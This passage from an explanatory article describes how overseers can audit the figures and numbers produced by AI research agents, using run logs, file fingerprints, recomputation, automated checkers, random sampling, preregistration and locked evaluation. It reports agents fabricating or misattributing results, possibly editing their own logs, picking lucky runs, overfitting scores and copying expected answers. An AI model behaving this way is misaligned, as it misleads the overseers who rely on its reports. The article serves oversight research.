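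The numbers behind a graph are also not always raw data. A reader can use them to check the height of a bar, but someone may already have cleaned, averaged or selected them. Miyakawa acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on what counts as raw data. His team's public database on mouse behaviour contains measurements but not the video footage they came from.

### Which files an overseer needs

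An overseer can avoid much of this trouble by setting up record-keeping before the agent starts work. In the recipe example, five kinds of file would let the overseer trace the best-so-far line back to its source.

| File | What the overseer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Raw outputs: the classifier's answer for each test picture in each run | Whether the accuracy is correct and whether every run used the same pictures |
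| A list of all runs, including failures | Whether the winner came from ten attempts or 100, and what happened to runs that crashed |
| The seed of each run | Whether the run gives the same result again, and whether the agent reported only the best of several seeds |
| The exact version of the code and settings used for each run | Whether test pictures leaked into the training data, and whether the code did what the report describes |
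| The plotting script | Which file supplied the values, and whether the agent smoothed, dropped or typed in any of them |

An overseer needs all of these files together. With only the plotting script and a results table, they could redraw the line exactly and still not learn that the agent had left out 90 runs. With the code but no log, they could see what the agent was able to run, but not how many times it ran it.

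Developers publish code much more often than seeds or logs. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of systems came with code and 38% with seeds or logs. Either seeds or logs were enough to count, so the share with both may be lower. These rates are for public releases. A laboratory that runs an agent itself can save all its files whatever the developer published, but an outside reader can't.

Ding and colleagues point out that the Robot Scientist projects, which began studying yeast genes about two decades ago, already logged their hypotheses and the provenance of their results in machine-readable form. People could therefore audit each claim.

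### Who writes the record

Raw data and logs can be false if the agent controls them. Luo's team edited logs to match the faults they had planted, and an agent with permission to change its own log could edit it to hide a fault. It could also create a data file to support a number it had already reported. An agent's record can also be wrong by accident. Claude Fable 5's own checker reported every run complete when four planned experiments had never started.

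It is better for the software that launches the runs to write the record. It can number the runs in order and save each one's settings, seed, code version, start time and outcome. If the agent then leaves out run 63, the overseer will see a gap between 62 and 64. A simple program can find such a gap, whereas the reviewers in Litvak's test often had to notice missing information with nothing to compare the paper against. This works only if the agent has no other way to launch a run.

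The system could still record a false result, because it will save "80.4%" even if the agent's script prints that number without testing anything. To prevent this, the script can output the classifier's answer for each picture, and a separate program can compare those answers with the correct ones and calculate the accuracy. If the agent cannot read the correct answers or change the separate program, it will have difficulty inventing answers that score well.

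The agent could also change a file after the run ends. Read-only storage prevents this by letting the agent read old files but not edit or delete them. A **file fingerprint**, or cryptographic hash, makes changes detectable. It is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. With a modern method, changing a single digit produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. If the system stores the fingerprint when the run ends, the overseer can recalculate it months later and compare the two. The stored fingerprint must also be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could replace both the file and its fingerprint.

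PaperAnchor, a tool that recalculates the numbers in an agent's paper, uses a similar safeguard. It takes a snapshot of the project's files before the agent starts writing, and accepts a data file as evidence only if the file is in the snapshot and has not changed since. This prevents the agent from creating a data file during writing and citing it as evidence. But the snapshot would still include any data the agent invented earlier, while running the experiments. A fingerprint has the same limit, since it shows that a file is unchanged but not that its contents were ever true.

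Some faults do not appear in any of these records. For example, a language model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, before the project began. Luo and colleagues warn that their auditing method may miss faults that never appear in the logs.

### Logs that are too long to read

A complete log can be too long for anyone to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents broad topics in optimisation and physical science and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take months to review. They also describe a mathematics project in which Claude wrote about 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about nine months of full-time work to read them once.

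A reviewer can answer many questions with search tools instead of reading the log. In the recipe example, a short program could count the runs, list those that crashed and find every run that used the winning settings. This is another reason for the experiment system to save the same details for each run in the same format, since a program can count table entries much more reliably than it can interpret an agent's notes.

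For questions that do require reading, an AI auditor can point the overseer to particular passages to check. A false alarm then takes up time but need not lead to a wrong decision. A missed fault is harder to deal with. Luo's auditor missed about 22% of the faulty projects even with the logs and code, so an overseer shouldn't assume a project is sound because the auditor flagged nothing.

Random checks can catch some faulty runs. If five of the 100 runs are faulty and the overseer closely examines 20 chosen at random, the chance that those 20 include at least one faulty run is about 68%. If only one run is faulty, the chance is 20%, so the overseer should always examine the winning run as well.

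### Data that an overseer can't share

Some raw data must stay private. In the study by Archer and colleagues, 26 of the 49 authors who set conditions on sharing cited ethical or legal restrictions, and 15 said the data were proprietary. *Molecular Brain* allows exceptions for reasons like these, but authors must explain them in the paper and the editors must approve them. AI developers also keep some information secret, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence show.

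Confidentiality mainly affects outsiders. A hospital or company can still give its own overseer the full record and let an independent auditor inspect it under a nondisclosure agreement. It can also publish the fingerprints of its data files with the results. The fingerprint of a large data file doesn't reveal its contents, but an auditor who later gains access can use it to confirm that the file is the one the organization had when it published. Until then, other readers have to rely on the organization's word that the data support the figure.

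## What does independent replotting catch, and what does it miss?

Replotting means redrawing a figure from the underlying data with code that the original author did not write. It catches faults in the drawing, such as a misleading axis, but a figure can pass this check and still show an improvement that doesn't exist. To find out whether the improvement is real, an overseer has to examine the raw data or the experiment itself, or test the result on data that nobody has used yet.

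### Four levels of check

An overseer can check a figure at four levels, each of which takes less of the agent's work on trust.

- **Redrawing** takes the plotted values and draws them again with new code.
- **Recomputing** calculates the plotted values from the raw data, also with new code.
- **Rerunning** carries out the experiment again with new seeds.
- **Repeating on new data** carries it out on data that played no part in the project.

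| | Fabrication | Misattribution | Selective reporting | Misleading encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing | No | No | No | Usually |
| Recomputing | Yes, unless the raw data are invented too | Usually | Only if the raw data include the unreported runs | Hidden smoothing and mislabelled error bars |
| Rerunning | If the false value differs from the true one by more than the noise | If the two values differ by more than the noise | Lucky runs | No |
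| Repeating on new data | As for rerunning | As for rerunning | Lucky runs, and results that hold only on one test set | No |

A check that takes more work can miss errors that an easier one would catch. Suppose the agent in the recipe example invents an accuracy of 80.4% for the run that crashed. Rerunning the experiment would not expose the invention, because a real run could easily have scored 80.4%. Recomputing the accuracy would, because the crashed run left no answers to calculate it from. An overseer who reruns an experiment but plots the new values on the same cut axis will also get the same false impression as before.

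The best-so-far line in that example ends at about 81.25%, although none of the 100 changes helped. An overseer who redraws it gets the same line. Recomputing every accuracy from the classifier's million stored answers also gives 81.25%, because the winning run did score that, so neither check reveals that the gain is false. Training the winning recipe with 20 new seeds does reveal it, because the average accuracy falls back to about 80%.

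Recomputing can still raise a suspicion that none of the changes helped. If the overseer plots all 100 accuracies as separate points, they will see a flat cloud around 80%. But the plot would look much the same if one change had truly raised accuracy by a percentage point, so the overseer would need new runs to tell the two cases apart.

One new run is not enough, because a useless recipe scores above 80.5% about one time in six, and an overseer might take such a score as partial confirmation. In the Replica tests by Falck and colleagues, the agent that mislabelled a temperature axis had also trained its model only once for each amount of data and shown no uncertainty. The competing agent, Faraday, trained the model five times for each amount and showed the spread.

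Rerunning the experiment with new seeds doesn't expose data leakage, because leakage raises the score on every run. Testing on new pictures would remove the false gain, but only if the overseer keeps them away from the agent's code until training is over. Otherwise the bug that leaked the old pictures could leak the new ones too.

### Statcheck and GRIM

Two automated checks from psychology need only the printed paper. The first, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which reflect the sample size) that papers usually print beside them. For example, a *t* statistic of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.055. If the paper prints 0.045, the numbers are grossly inconsistent, because the error turns a non-significant result into a significant one.

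*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used statcheck to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency that may have affected a conclusion. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant. This could be because researchers recheck only disappointing results, or because journals prefer significant ones.

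The program is mostly accurate. In validation studies cited by *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, it caught more than 83% of inconsistencies and passed more than 96% of consistent results.

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, tests whether a printed average is possible. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported average of 6.98. Their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives an average of 6.96 and 175 gives 7.00, so 6.98 is impossible.

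The test becomes less useful as samples grow. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied GRIM to four papers about pizza from one Cornell laboratory, notes that averages of whole numbers printed to two decimal places can be impossible only in samples smaller than 100. An overseer can apply the same reasoning to a small benchmark. With 40 questions, accuracy moves in steps of 2.5 points, so one run cannot score 81%. With the 10,000 pictures in the recipe example, accuracy moves in steps of 0.01 points, so any score printed to one decimal place is possible.

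Neither check shows where a number came from. If an agent invented a test statistic and then calculated the matching p-value, the result would pass statcheck.

### Tracing a number to a file

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for the source of each number in the agent's result files. It works in four steps.

1. It extracts each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper's source text, along with the words around it. For a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
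2. It searches the result files for values that round to that number. It ignores the agent's prose and code, since a number in a note is not evidence that a run produced it.
3. It scores how many words the number's context shares with the label of each matching value.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which differ from the number only in the last digits. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the number only if its score passes a threshold and beats every decoy.

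Steps three and four are necessary because the earlier audit showed that most unsupported numbers are real values taken from the wrong place, and a plain search would not catch them.

Annotators had labelled 211 reported results by hand. The program certified 85 of them, and the annotators had judged 78 of those traceable to the right source, a precision of 92%. But after adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that the program certifies only about 23% of all results.

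A number that the program does not certify may well be correct. In the held-out test sample, 19 of the 31 uncertified results were traceable, so an overseer who treated uncertified numbers as false would reject more sound numbers than unsound ones. The program misses traceable results when a sentence reports several numbers and so shares few words with any one label, or when a file contains many similar values and the decoys match equally well.

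The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised more of the traceable results than the program did (95%), but it also accepted more of the 53 results that lacked support (19, compared with the program's seven). On results that had not been used to tune either method's rivals, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. An overseer could therefore accept the results that both approve and review the rest.

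### A recipe for every number

PaperAnchor, by Nguyen and Bagci, avoids the search by making the agent state where each number comes from. Whenever the agent adds or changes a number, it must also write a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the value from the raw data. A program runs the recipe and passes the number if it meets three conditions:

- The recipe's unrounded result rounds to the printed number.
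- The recipe reads at least one data file, and every file it reads was there before the writing began and has not changed since. Prose notes don't count.
- The recipe neither contains the printed number nor does its own rounding.

If the text gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421, the agent gets a message with the line and the recipe's value. The message includes instructions to check that the recipe calculates what the sentence claims, and then to correct the number, never the recipe.

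To test the method on natural errors, members of the team recalculated 122 numbers that agents had written, without seeing any model's verdict. They found 16 errors. PaperAnchor had caught 14 of them, and a program that looked for matching stored values had caught three. PaperAnchor had also flagged 27 numbers that the team judged correct, although the 122 deliberately included every number that it or another checker had flagged.

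Both misses occurred because the recipe and the paper's sentence contained the same mistake about what to count, so rerunning the recipe could only repeat it. In one case, both gave 14 data series, but two of those were variants of others, so the correct count was 12.

### When the agent has to remember to check

Nguyen and Bagci also measured how much it matters who starts the check. They planted 138 errors in 24 papers, and 96 of the errors made the paper's own method look better. They then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise each paper in response to a review.

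| How the check ran | Average planted errors left per paper |
|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 |
| The agent could run it as a command | 2.96 |
| No check, but the system refused some edits at random | 2.71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 audited the finished paper | 0.12 |
| The check ran by itself after every edit | 0 |

Offering the agent the check made almost no difference, even though the program and rules were the same as when the check ran automatically. Blocking edits until the numbers were right also removed every error, but took more than twice as many turns as sending a message after the edit. The messages worked even when the agent had instructions not to weaken the paper's headline results.

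The optional check failed with one model, Sonnet. When offered the check, Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven planted errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 left none. Both spent five to six times as many turns on each paper as Sonnet did, and the study did not test them without the check, so the offer may not be why they did better. An overseer can avoid this uncertainty by running the check automatically.

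The zero in the table comes from a favourable test, in which each planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe. An automatic check can also fail without anyone noticing. In early runs, PaperAnchor sometimes exceeded its time limit and did nothing, which looked the same as a pass. Its developers recommend keeping a log of every decision.

### Checkers that read and run the code

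*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes data-to-paper, a system whose agents form hypotheses, analyse a dataset that a person supplies, and write the paper. The system tracks the flow of information between these steps so that a reader can trace a result back to the code that produced it. The reader still has to decide whether that code was appropriate.

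*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) uses a coding agent to check a paper's results. The agent extracts the results and checks them against the code and logs. If reading these doesn't settle a result, it runs the experiment. It then marks the result as verified, as one of three kinds of fabrication (in the data, the experiment or the reported value), or as unverifiable because the code is missing or the evidence is insufficient. "Fabrication" here covers any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output, so it includes misattribution and ordinary bugs.

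Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 faults that the tool reported in 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%. They did not search the papers for faults it had missed, so a report of a fault is much more informative than a report of none. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a similar tool, ReAgent, which also reads an agent's code and runs it.

### What a version for figures would need

Most of these tools would miss a wrong plot. Statcheck and GRIM need printed statistics. PaperAnchor and the program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues read the paper's source text, where a plot is only the name of an image file. FabScore does treat figures as claims, and its instructions sensibly require the checker to find stored data that correspond to what the figure shows, not just the finished image among the agent's files.

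PaperAnchor's method could extend to plots if the plotting script saved a table of everything it drew, including each point, error bar and axis limit. The agent would write one recipe for each curve or set of bars instead of one for each number. A program would run the recipes on the raw data and compare the results with the table. It could also check the axes against fixed rules, as Tonglet's team did.

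The program should then draw the final image itself, so that the agent cannot alter it after the check. PaperAnchor has an equivalent mode for text, in which the agent writes a placeholder and the program fills in the number.

The caption is harder to check. Each recipe comes with a one-line description of what it calculates, and a person or a second model would have to compare that line with the caption.

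The best-so-far line in the recipe example would pass even a complete version of this check, because the running maximum of the 100 real accuracies is exactly what the agent plotted.

### How often results can be regenerated, and at what cost

Recomputing a published result requires files that still work. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues built SocSci-Repro-Bench to test how well agents reproduce results that people have already reproduced. They ran the code from 54 social science papers three times by hand and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time. They turned these into 211 tasks and added ten that were impossible because data were missing. Some tasks required the agent to regenerate a plot and read something from it, such as which measure had the largest coefficient.

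Claude Code (using Opus 4.6) completed 93.4% of the 221 tasks correctly and Codex (using GPT-5.3-Codex) 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks, often because it could not install a missing package or fix a file path that existed only on the original author's computer. The newer versions of both models probably do better.

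The human success rate on the 211 possible tasks was 100% by design, because the team excluded papers that lacked usable data or code, or whose code did not regenerate at least two figures or tables. The test therefore doesn't measure how often people can regenerate published results in general. Ordinary papers would be harder for both people and agents.

Agent-written papers are a less favourable sample. FabScore checked 6,978 results from 144 such papers that came with code. It verified half of the results, found a mismatch in 21% and could not settle the other 29%. The papers came from systems released between 2024 and 2026. The rates varied widely between systems, and fewer than 1% of the newest system's results had mismatches.

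Many mismatches are easy to find. In 206 cases, FabScore found fault only with the reported value, and in 86% of these the value contradicted a log or result file that the agent had already saved. The checker found only 10% by running the code again. An overseer should therefore compare a figure with its stored results before starting new runs.

Each level of checking takes much more computing than the last. PaperAnchor rechecked every number in five of eight papers in under a second per paper, and the slowest paper took about 80 seconds. Rerunning an experiment takes as much computing as the original run, so training the winning recipe with 20 new seeds would take a fifth of the computing the agent used for its 100 changes. When a full rerun would take too much computing, a scaled-down one like those in Replica may be enough, though it would miss a result that appears only at full scale.

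Human judgement costs more than computing in cases like these. Falck and colleagues paid each expert £150 to rank three or six attempts at one figure, plus bonuses for completing several tasks.

### Checkers that share the author's mistakes

A second check of a figure adds less if it comes from the same source as the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of faulty figures. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faulty figures will get past both. But if the second checker misses half of the faulty figures that the first missed, 10% will get past both.

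Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when models come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a finding that, on one set of benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Better checkers will miss fewer faults, but adding a second one may help less than an overseer would hope.

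Song tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

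The study's records are also weak, as Song acknowledges. In one run, 92% of the supposed review findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Song could not confirm that a model had produced these findings as written, and so excluded the run.

An overseer can't tell from two checkers' agreement whether both are right or both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) exposes some shared errors by pairing each claim with its logical opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. An overseer could ask in separate sessions whether a figure's data show a gain and whether they show no gain, and distrust any checker that said yes to both. The method can't expose a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

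A checker that reuses the agent's code is as risky as one that uses the same model. In the river-basin analysis, where an agent failed to weight coastal grid cells by their share of land, a checker that called the agent's averaging function would have reproduced the wrong values exactly. An independent replot needs new code that starts from the raw data and a description of the quantity.

A checker can also pick up the author's mistakes from what it reads. For one audit, Nguyen and Bagci used a model that could see the writing agent's recipes. A later auditor without access to the recipes disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors the first had reported. In about ten of those, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the text.

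Knowing the expected answer has a similar effect. Without the original papers, Claude Code recognised all ten of the impossible tasks set by Alizadeh and colleagues. With the papers, its accuracy on those tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the data were missing. Adding the confirmatory prompt that swayed Codex on this benchmark did not lower Claude Code's accuracy further (70.0%). Ten tasks is a small sample, but hiding the agent's figure from the checker until the checker has produced its own is an easy precaution.

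### How many figures to check

An overseer who can't check every figure thoroughly can check a random sample. If a share *p* of all figures is faulty, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one faulty figure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When one figure in ten is faulty, the probability with 22 checks is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%.

| Share of figures that are faulty | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
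|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

These numbers hold only if the check always recognises a fault. If it recognises only half of them, the chance that 22 checks find one falls from 90% to about 68%. Redrawing 22 figures would catch none of the results that came out best only by chance, however many there were.

A clean sample also doesn't rule out faults in the agent's other figures. If all 22 sampled figures pass a check that would catch any fault, the overseer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 13% of the agent's figures are faulty. That may be good enough for choosing which idea to explore next, but not for deciding whether a system is safe to deploy.

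The sample must be random because the figures an overseer would naturally pick are not typical. Headline figures get the most attention from everyone, including the agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a possible case of this in Claude Opus 5.5's papers. The benchmark's judge used only two or three criteria per paper to assess whether numbers could be traced, and the agent usually met them. But the tracing program certified only 14% of the numbers in those papers, compared with 76% in GPT-6 Astra's. The researchers suspect that the judge looked mainly at headline values, which were right, while much of the rest was no easier to trace than weaker agents' numbers. They have not confirmed this with hand-labelled claims.

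Checking the most suspicious figures finds more faults per hour than checking a random sample, but it overstates the error rate, so the overseer can't use the result to estimate how many of the other figures are wrong. A sensible plan does both and counts the faults from each separately. The overseer should draw the random sample after the agent has submitted its work, so that the agent can't take more care over the figures that someone will check.

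The sample should also cover many reports. Figures in one report often come from the same data and code, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If one report in ten is faulty throughout and the others are sound, checking 22 figures from a single report has a 10% chance of finding a fault, while checking one figure from each of 22 reports has a 90% chance.

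## Can rules fixed before the result prevent selective reporting?

Rules fixed in advance can prevent much selective reporting, but only if someone checks the finished report against them. Human scientists often depart from their plans without saying so, and reviewers rarely notice. An overseer of research agents can prevent or detect such departures more easily, because software can enforce some of the rules and count every run.

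### Preregistration and registered reports

**Preregistration** means making a dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Readers can then tell which results came from testing a prediction and which ones the researchers found along the way.

A **registered report** goes further. The researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they have any results. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, even a null one, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then gain little by searching for a better result.

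*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas. But a 96% support rate is implausibly high, because studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only about 80% of hypotheses even if all of them were true.

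### How often researchers depart from their plans

Most preregistered studies have no promise from a journal to publish whatever the result, and researchers often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. All but two departed from the plan, and only one disclosed every departure.

Clinical trials have a similar problem. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined checks of 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% had at least one discrepancy between registration and publication in a primary outcome, the main thing a study sets out to measure. In one example, researchers registered sharpness of vision after six months but published the rate of short-sightedness over three years. The estimate includes some changes that the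 researchers disclosed, because many of the checks did not record disclosure.

Few reviewers catch such changes. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 preregistered articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. Reminding reviewers may not be enough, since sending them information about the registration did not reduce discrepancies in one trial.

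Comparing a plan with a report is tedious for a person, but a program can do much of the comparison if the plan is written as a list of settings rather than as prose.

### Planning a figure before the runs

In the recipe example, the agent can't know in advance which of its 100 changes will score highest. But the overseer can still decide beforehand how the agent will test that change and what the final figure will show.

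| Part of the figure | What the plan could fix |
|---|---|
| Metric | Accuracy on 10,000 held-out pictures |
| Vertical axis | From 78% to 83%, with points instead of bars |
| Baseline | The unchanged recipe, tuned with as many runs as the new one |
| Seeds | 20 new seeds for each recipe, all plotted |
| Error bars | 95% confidence intervals |
| Caption | The number of changes tried, taken from the log |
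| Decision | Adopt the winner if its average is at least 0.5 points higher |

With 20 seeds for each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.16 points. A recipe with no true gain would therefore pass the threshold through seed noise less than once in 1,000 times. But a recipe with a true gain of exactly 0.5 points would fail half the time.

If the experiments themselves use language models, the plan needs more detail. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies that treat AI agents as experimental subjects. Researchers would state the exact model version, the full prompts, the limit on retries and how many prompts they tried beforehand.

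The agent must not be able to rewrite the plan later. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a register to which an agent can only add entries. A cryptographic fingerprint links each entry to the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain. The agent also states a probability for each hypothesis, and must give a new one, with reasons, whenever it adds evidence.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to agents that trained a simulated four-legged robot to avoid obstacles. Before each experiment, an agent filled in a card with its prediction and the result that would prove it wrong. The agent could not change the card's predictions once the experiment ran. The agents rejected about three-quarters of their own hypotheses, whereas hypotheses in ordinary psychology articles have a 96% success rate. The researchers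 did not run the same system without the cards, so the cards may not be the reason for the difference.

The rule for seeds can still let luck inflate the results. The system ran each experiment with one seed and added two more only if the first result looked promising. An average of all three would include that first score, which may have been high by chance. Reporting only the later two would avoid this.

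### Locking the evaluation

A plan that names the metric does little to prevent selective reporting if the agent also writes the code that calculates it. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a team led by researchers at Meta tested the effect of taking control of this calculation away from agents working on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle.

The researchers divided the labelled data once, before the search. Agents trained their models on 80% of the data. A separate program scored each model on another 10% and returned only the score to the agent. The final model was chosen using scores on the last 10%, and neither the agents nor the search process received those scores.

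With this locked evaluation, the agents' average standing against human competitors rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. When agents split the data and reported the scores themselves, they reached the 57th percentile after 24 hours and then stopped improving. In some cases, a bug in an agent's scoring code produced a perfect score that no later model could beat.

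Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stagnation mainly to noisy and inconsistent scoring. Choosing the final model with unseen data made little difference, though it should have helped a lot if the agents had been fitting their models to quirks of the search data.

### An auditable search at the Philadelphia Fed

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, combines these rules in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The method builds on Karpathy's autoresearch and has four ingredients:

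- a written contract that tells the agent its goal, its limits and its budget of experiments
- an evaluator that the agent may not change, which runs each candidate on the same data and returns one score
- a single script that the agent may edit
- a log of every experiment, marked as kept, discarded or crashed

After the search ended, Shin added a test on later data that he assembled only then, so the agent could not have found them in its files.

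The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. A simple average is hard to beat. An earlier method by Diebold and Shin drops some forecasters and weights the rest more equally, but it has two settings that the original study chose with hindsight. The agent had to find a rule that chooses these settings using only past data.

Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, ran 661 experiments across three separate searches. The table compares the error of each search's final method with that of the simple average.

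| Search | Experiments | Error on the search data (2000–2016) | Error on the later data (2017–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

The best-so-far line would have looked impressive for all three searches. In the later test, two of the three gains shrank to well under half their original size, and the third became a loss.

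It is uncertain whether even the two remaining methods are better than the simple average. The later data cover only 36 quarters, and if the methods were no better, gains this large would occur about 18% and 13% of the time. The model may also have learned about the economy of those years during its training, even though the data were not in its workspace.

The contract prohibited the agent from combining the method with others, but it also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. The log showed that in Search 2 the agent moved from choosing the two settings to ranking forecasters and correcting for their recent errors. Without that correction, Search 2's advantage on the later data shrank from 19% to 1%. An overseer who read only the final score might have credited the wrong method.

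Shin distinguishes rules that software can enforce, such as which file the agent may edit, from rules that depend on meaning, such as which methods count as a combination. A person has to read the log to find out whether the agent followed the second kind.

### Why held-out data wear out

A held-out test gives an unbiased score only while its results don't influence the search. Suppose the overseer in the recipe example keeps rejecting the winner and sending the agent back until 20 recipes have been tested on the same 10,000 held-out pictures. The choice of pictures gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the recipes were equally good and their mistakes unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 0.75 points too high on average. Running more seeds would not remove this error, because it comes from the choice of pictures. The real error would probably be smaller, since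 similar classifiers tend to get the same pictures wrong.

One remedy is to tell the agent less. Under a **ladder mechanism**, it learns only whether each new model beat the previous best, not by how much. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, show how this limits the damage. Suppose the answers could have led the agent to at most *N* different models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the scores of all of them on *n* held-out examples will then be within this distance of their true values:

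√(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*)

With yes-or-no answers, *N* is small enough to count. For 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed error bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *N*, but 4.7 points is still too wide to confirm a one-point gain.

In practice, reusing the same data for scoring did less harm than the theory allows. The researchers had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds. The agents saw full scores on one set of data, and these stayed close to the scores on a second set that the agents never saw. Giving the agents yes-or-no answers instead of full scores worked just as well.

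The researchers argue that this is because good methods can be described briefly. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of each improved model in 32 tokens, or roughly 24 words, which left little room for quirks of the test data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original's performance or beat it.

The agents overfitted when they could read the test examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, their score on the test examples was more than 10% better than on unseen data. New agents working from a 128-token description reproduced none of those 38 scores and failed to reproduce six of the other 64. An overseer could check a result by having a new agent rebuild the winning solution from a short description.

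These results are less reassuring for a search like the recipe example. The ladder probably worked because the agents were choosing between approaches that differed widely, while the results of the 100 recipe changes differ only by noise.

### Showing every reasonable analysis

A plan usually commits the agent to one analysis, and that choice may be arbitrary. The agent can instead run all the reasonable analyses and show every result. A **specification curve** plots the estimates from lowest to highest. A grid below the plot marks the choices behind each estimate, so readers can see whether the headline result is typical and which choices change it.

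Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards an irrelevant number. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models with similar results and presented them as a test of robustness.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents using four language models analysed three datasets in 4,946 runs. One question was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate, but the agents chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to use. An AI auditor then rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

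Among valid runs on a question about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. They varied with how many other factors the agent adjusted for, which type of regression it used, how it calculated standard errors and how it pooled different election years.

Agents told to maximise the evidence for a hypothesis concluded in its favour more often than agents told to be sceptical, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most biased instruction and 23% under the neutral one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The study used older models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

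A specification curve can be biased if the agent chooses which analyses to include. Vaccaro proposes registering the full list of analyses in advance and reporting them all. A detailed plan can also narrow the spread of estimates. When Bertran, Fogliato and Wu gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the referees, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own.

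A specification curve would not expose the problem in the recipe search, because every analysis of the winning run would use the same lucky result and show a gain.

### Trying to refute a result first

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that an agent try to refute a claim before anyone reports it. Careful scientists have always wanted such tests but often lacked the time. They argue that if an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce the best attempts at refutation just as easily.

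To show why rules need to be fixed before the result, two agents were given the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods.

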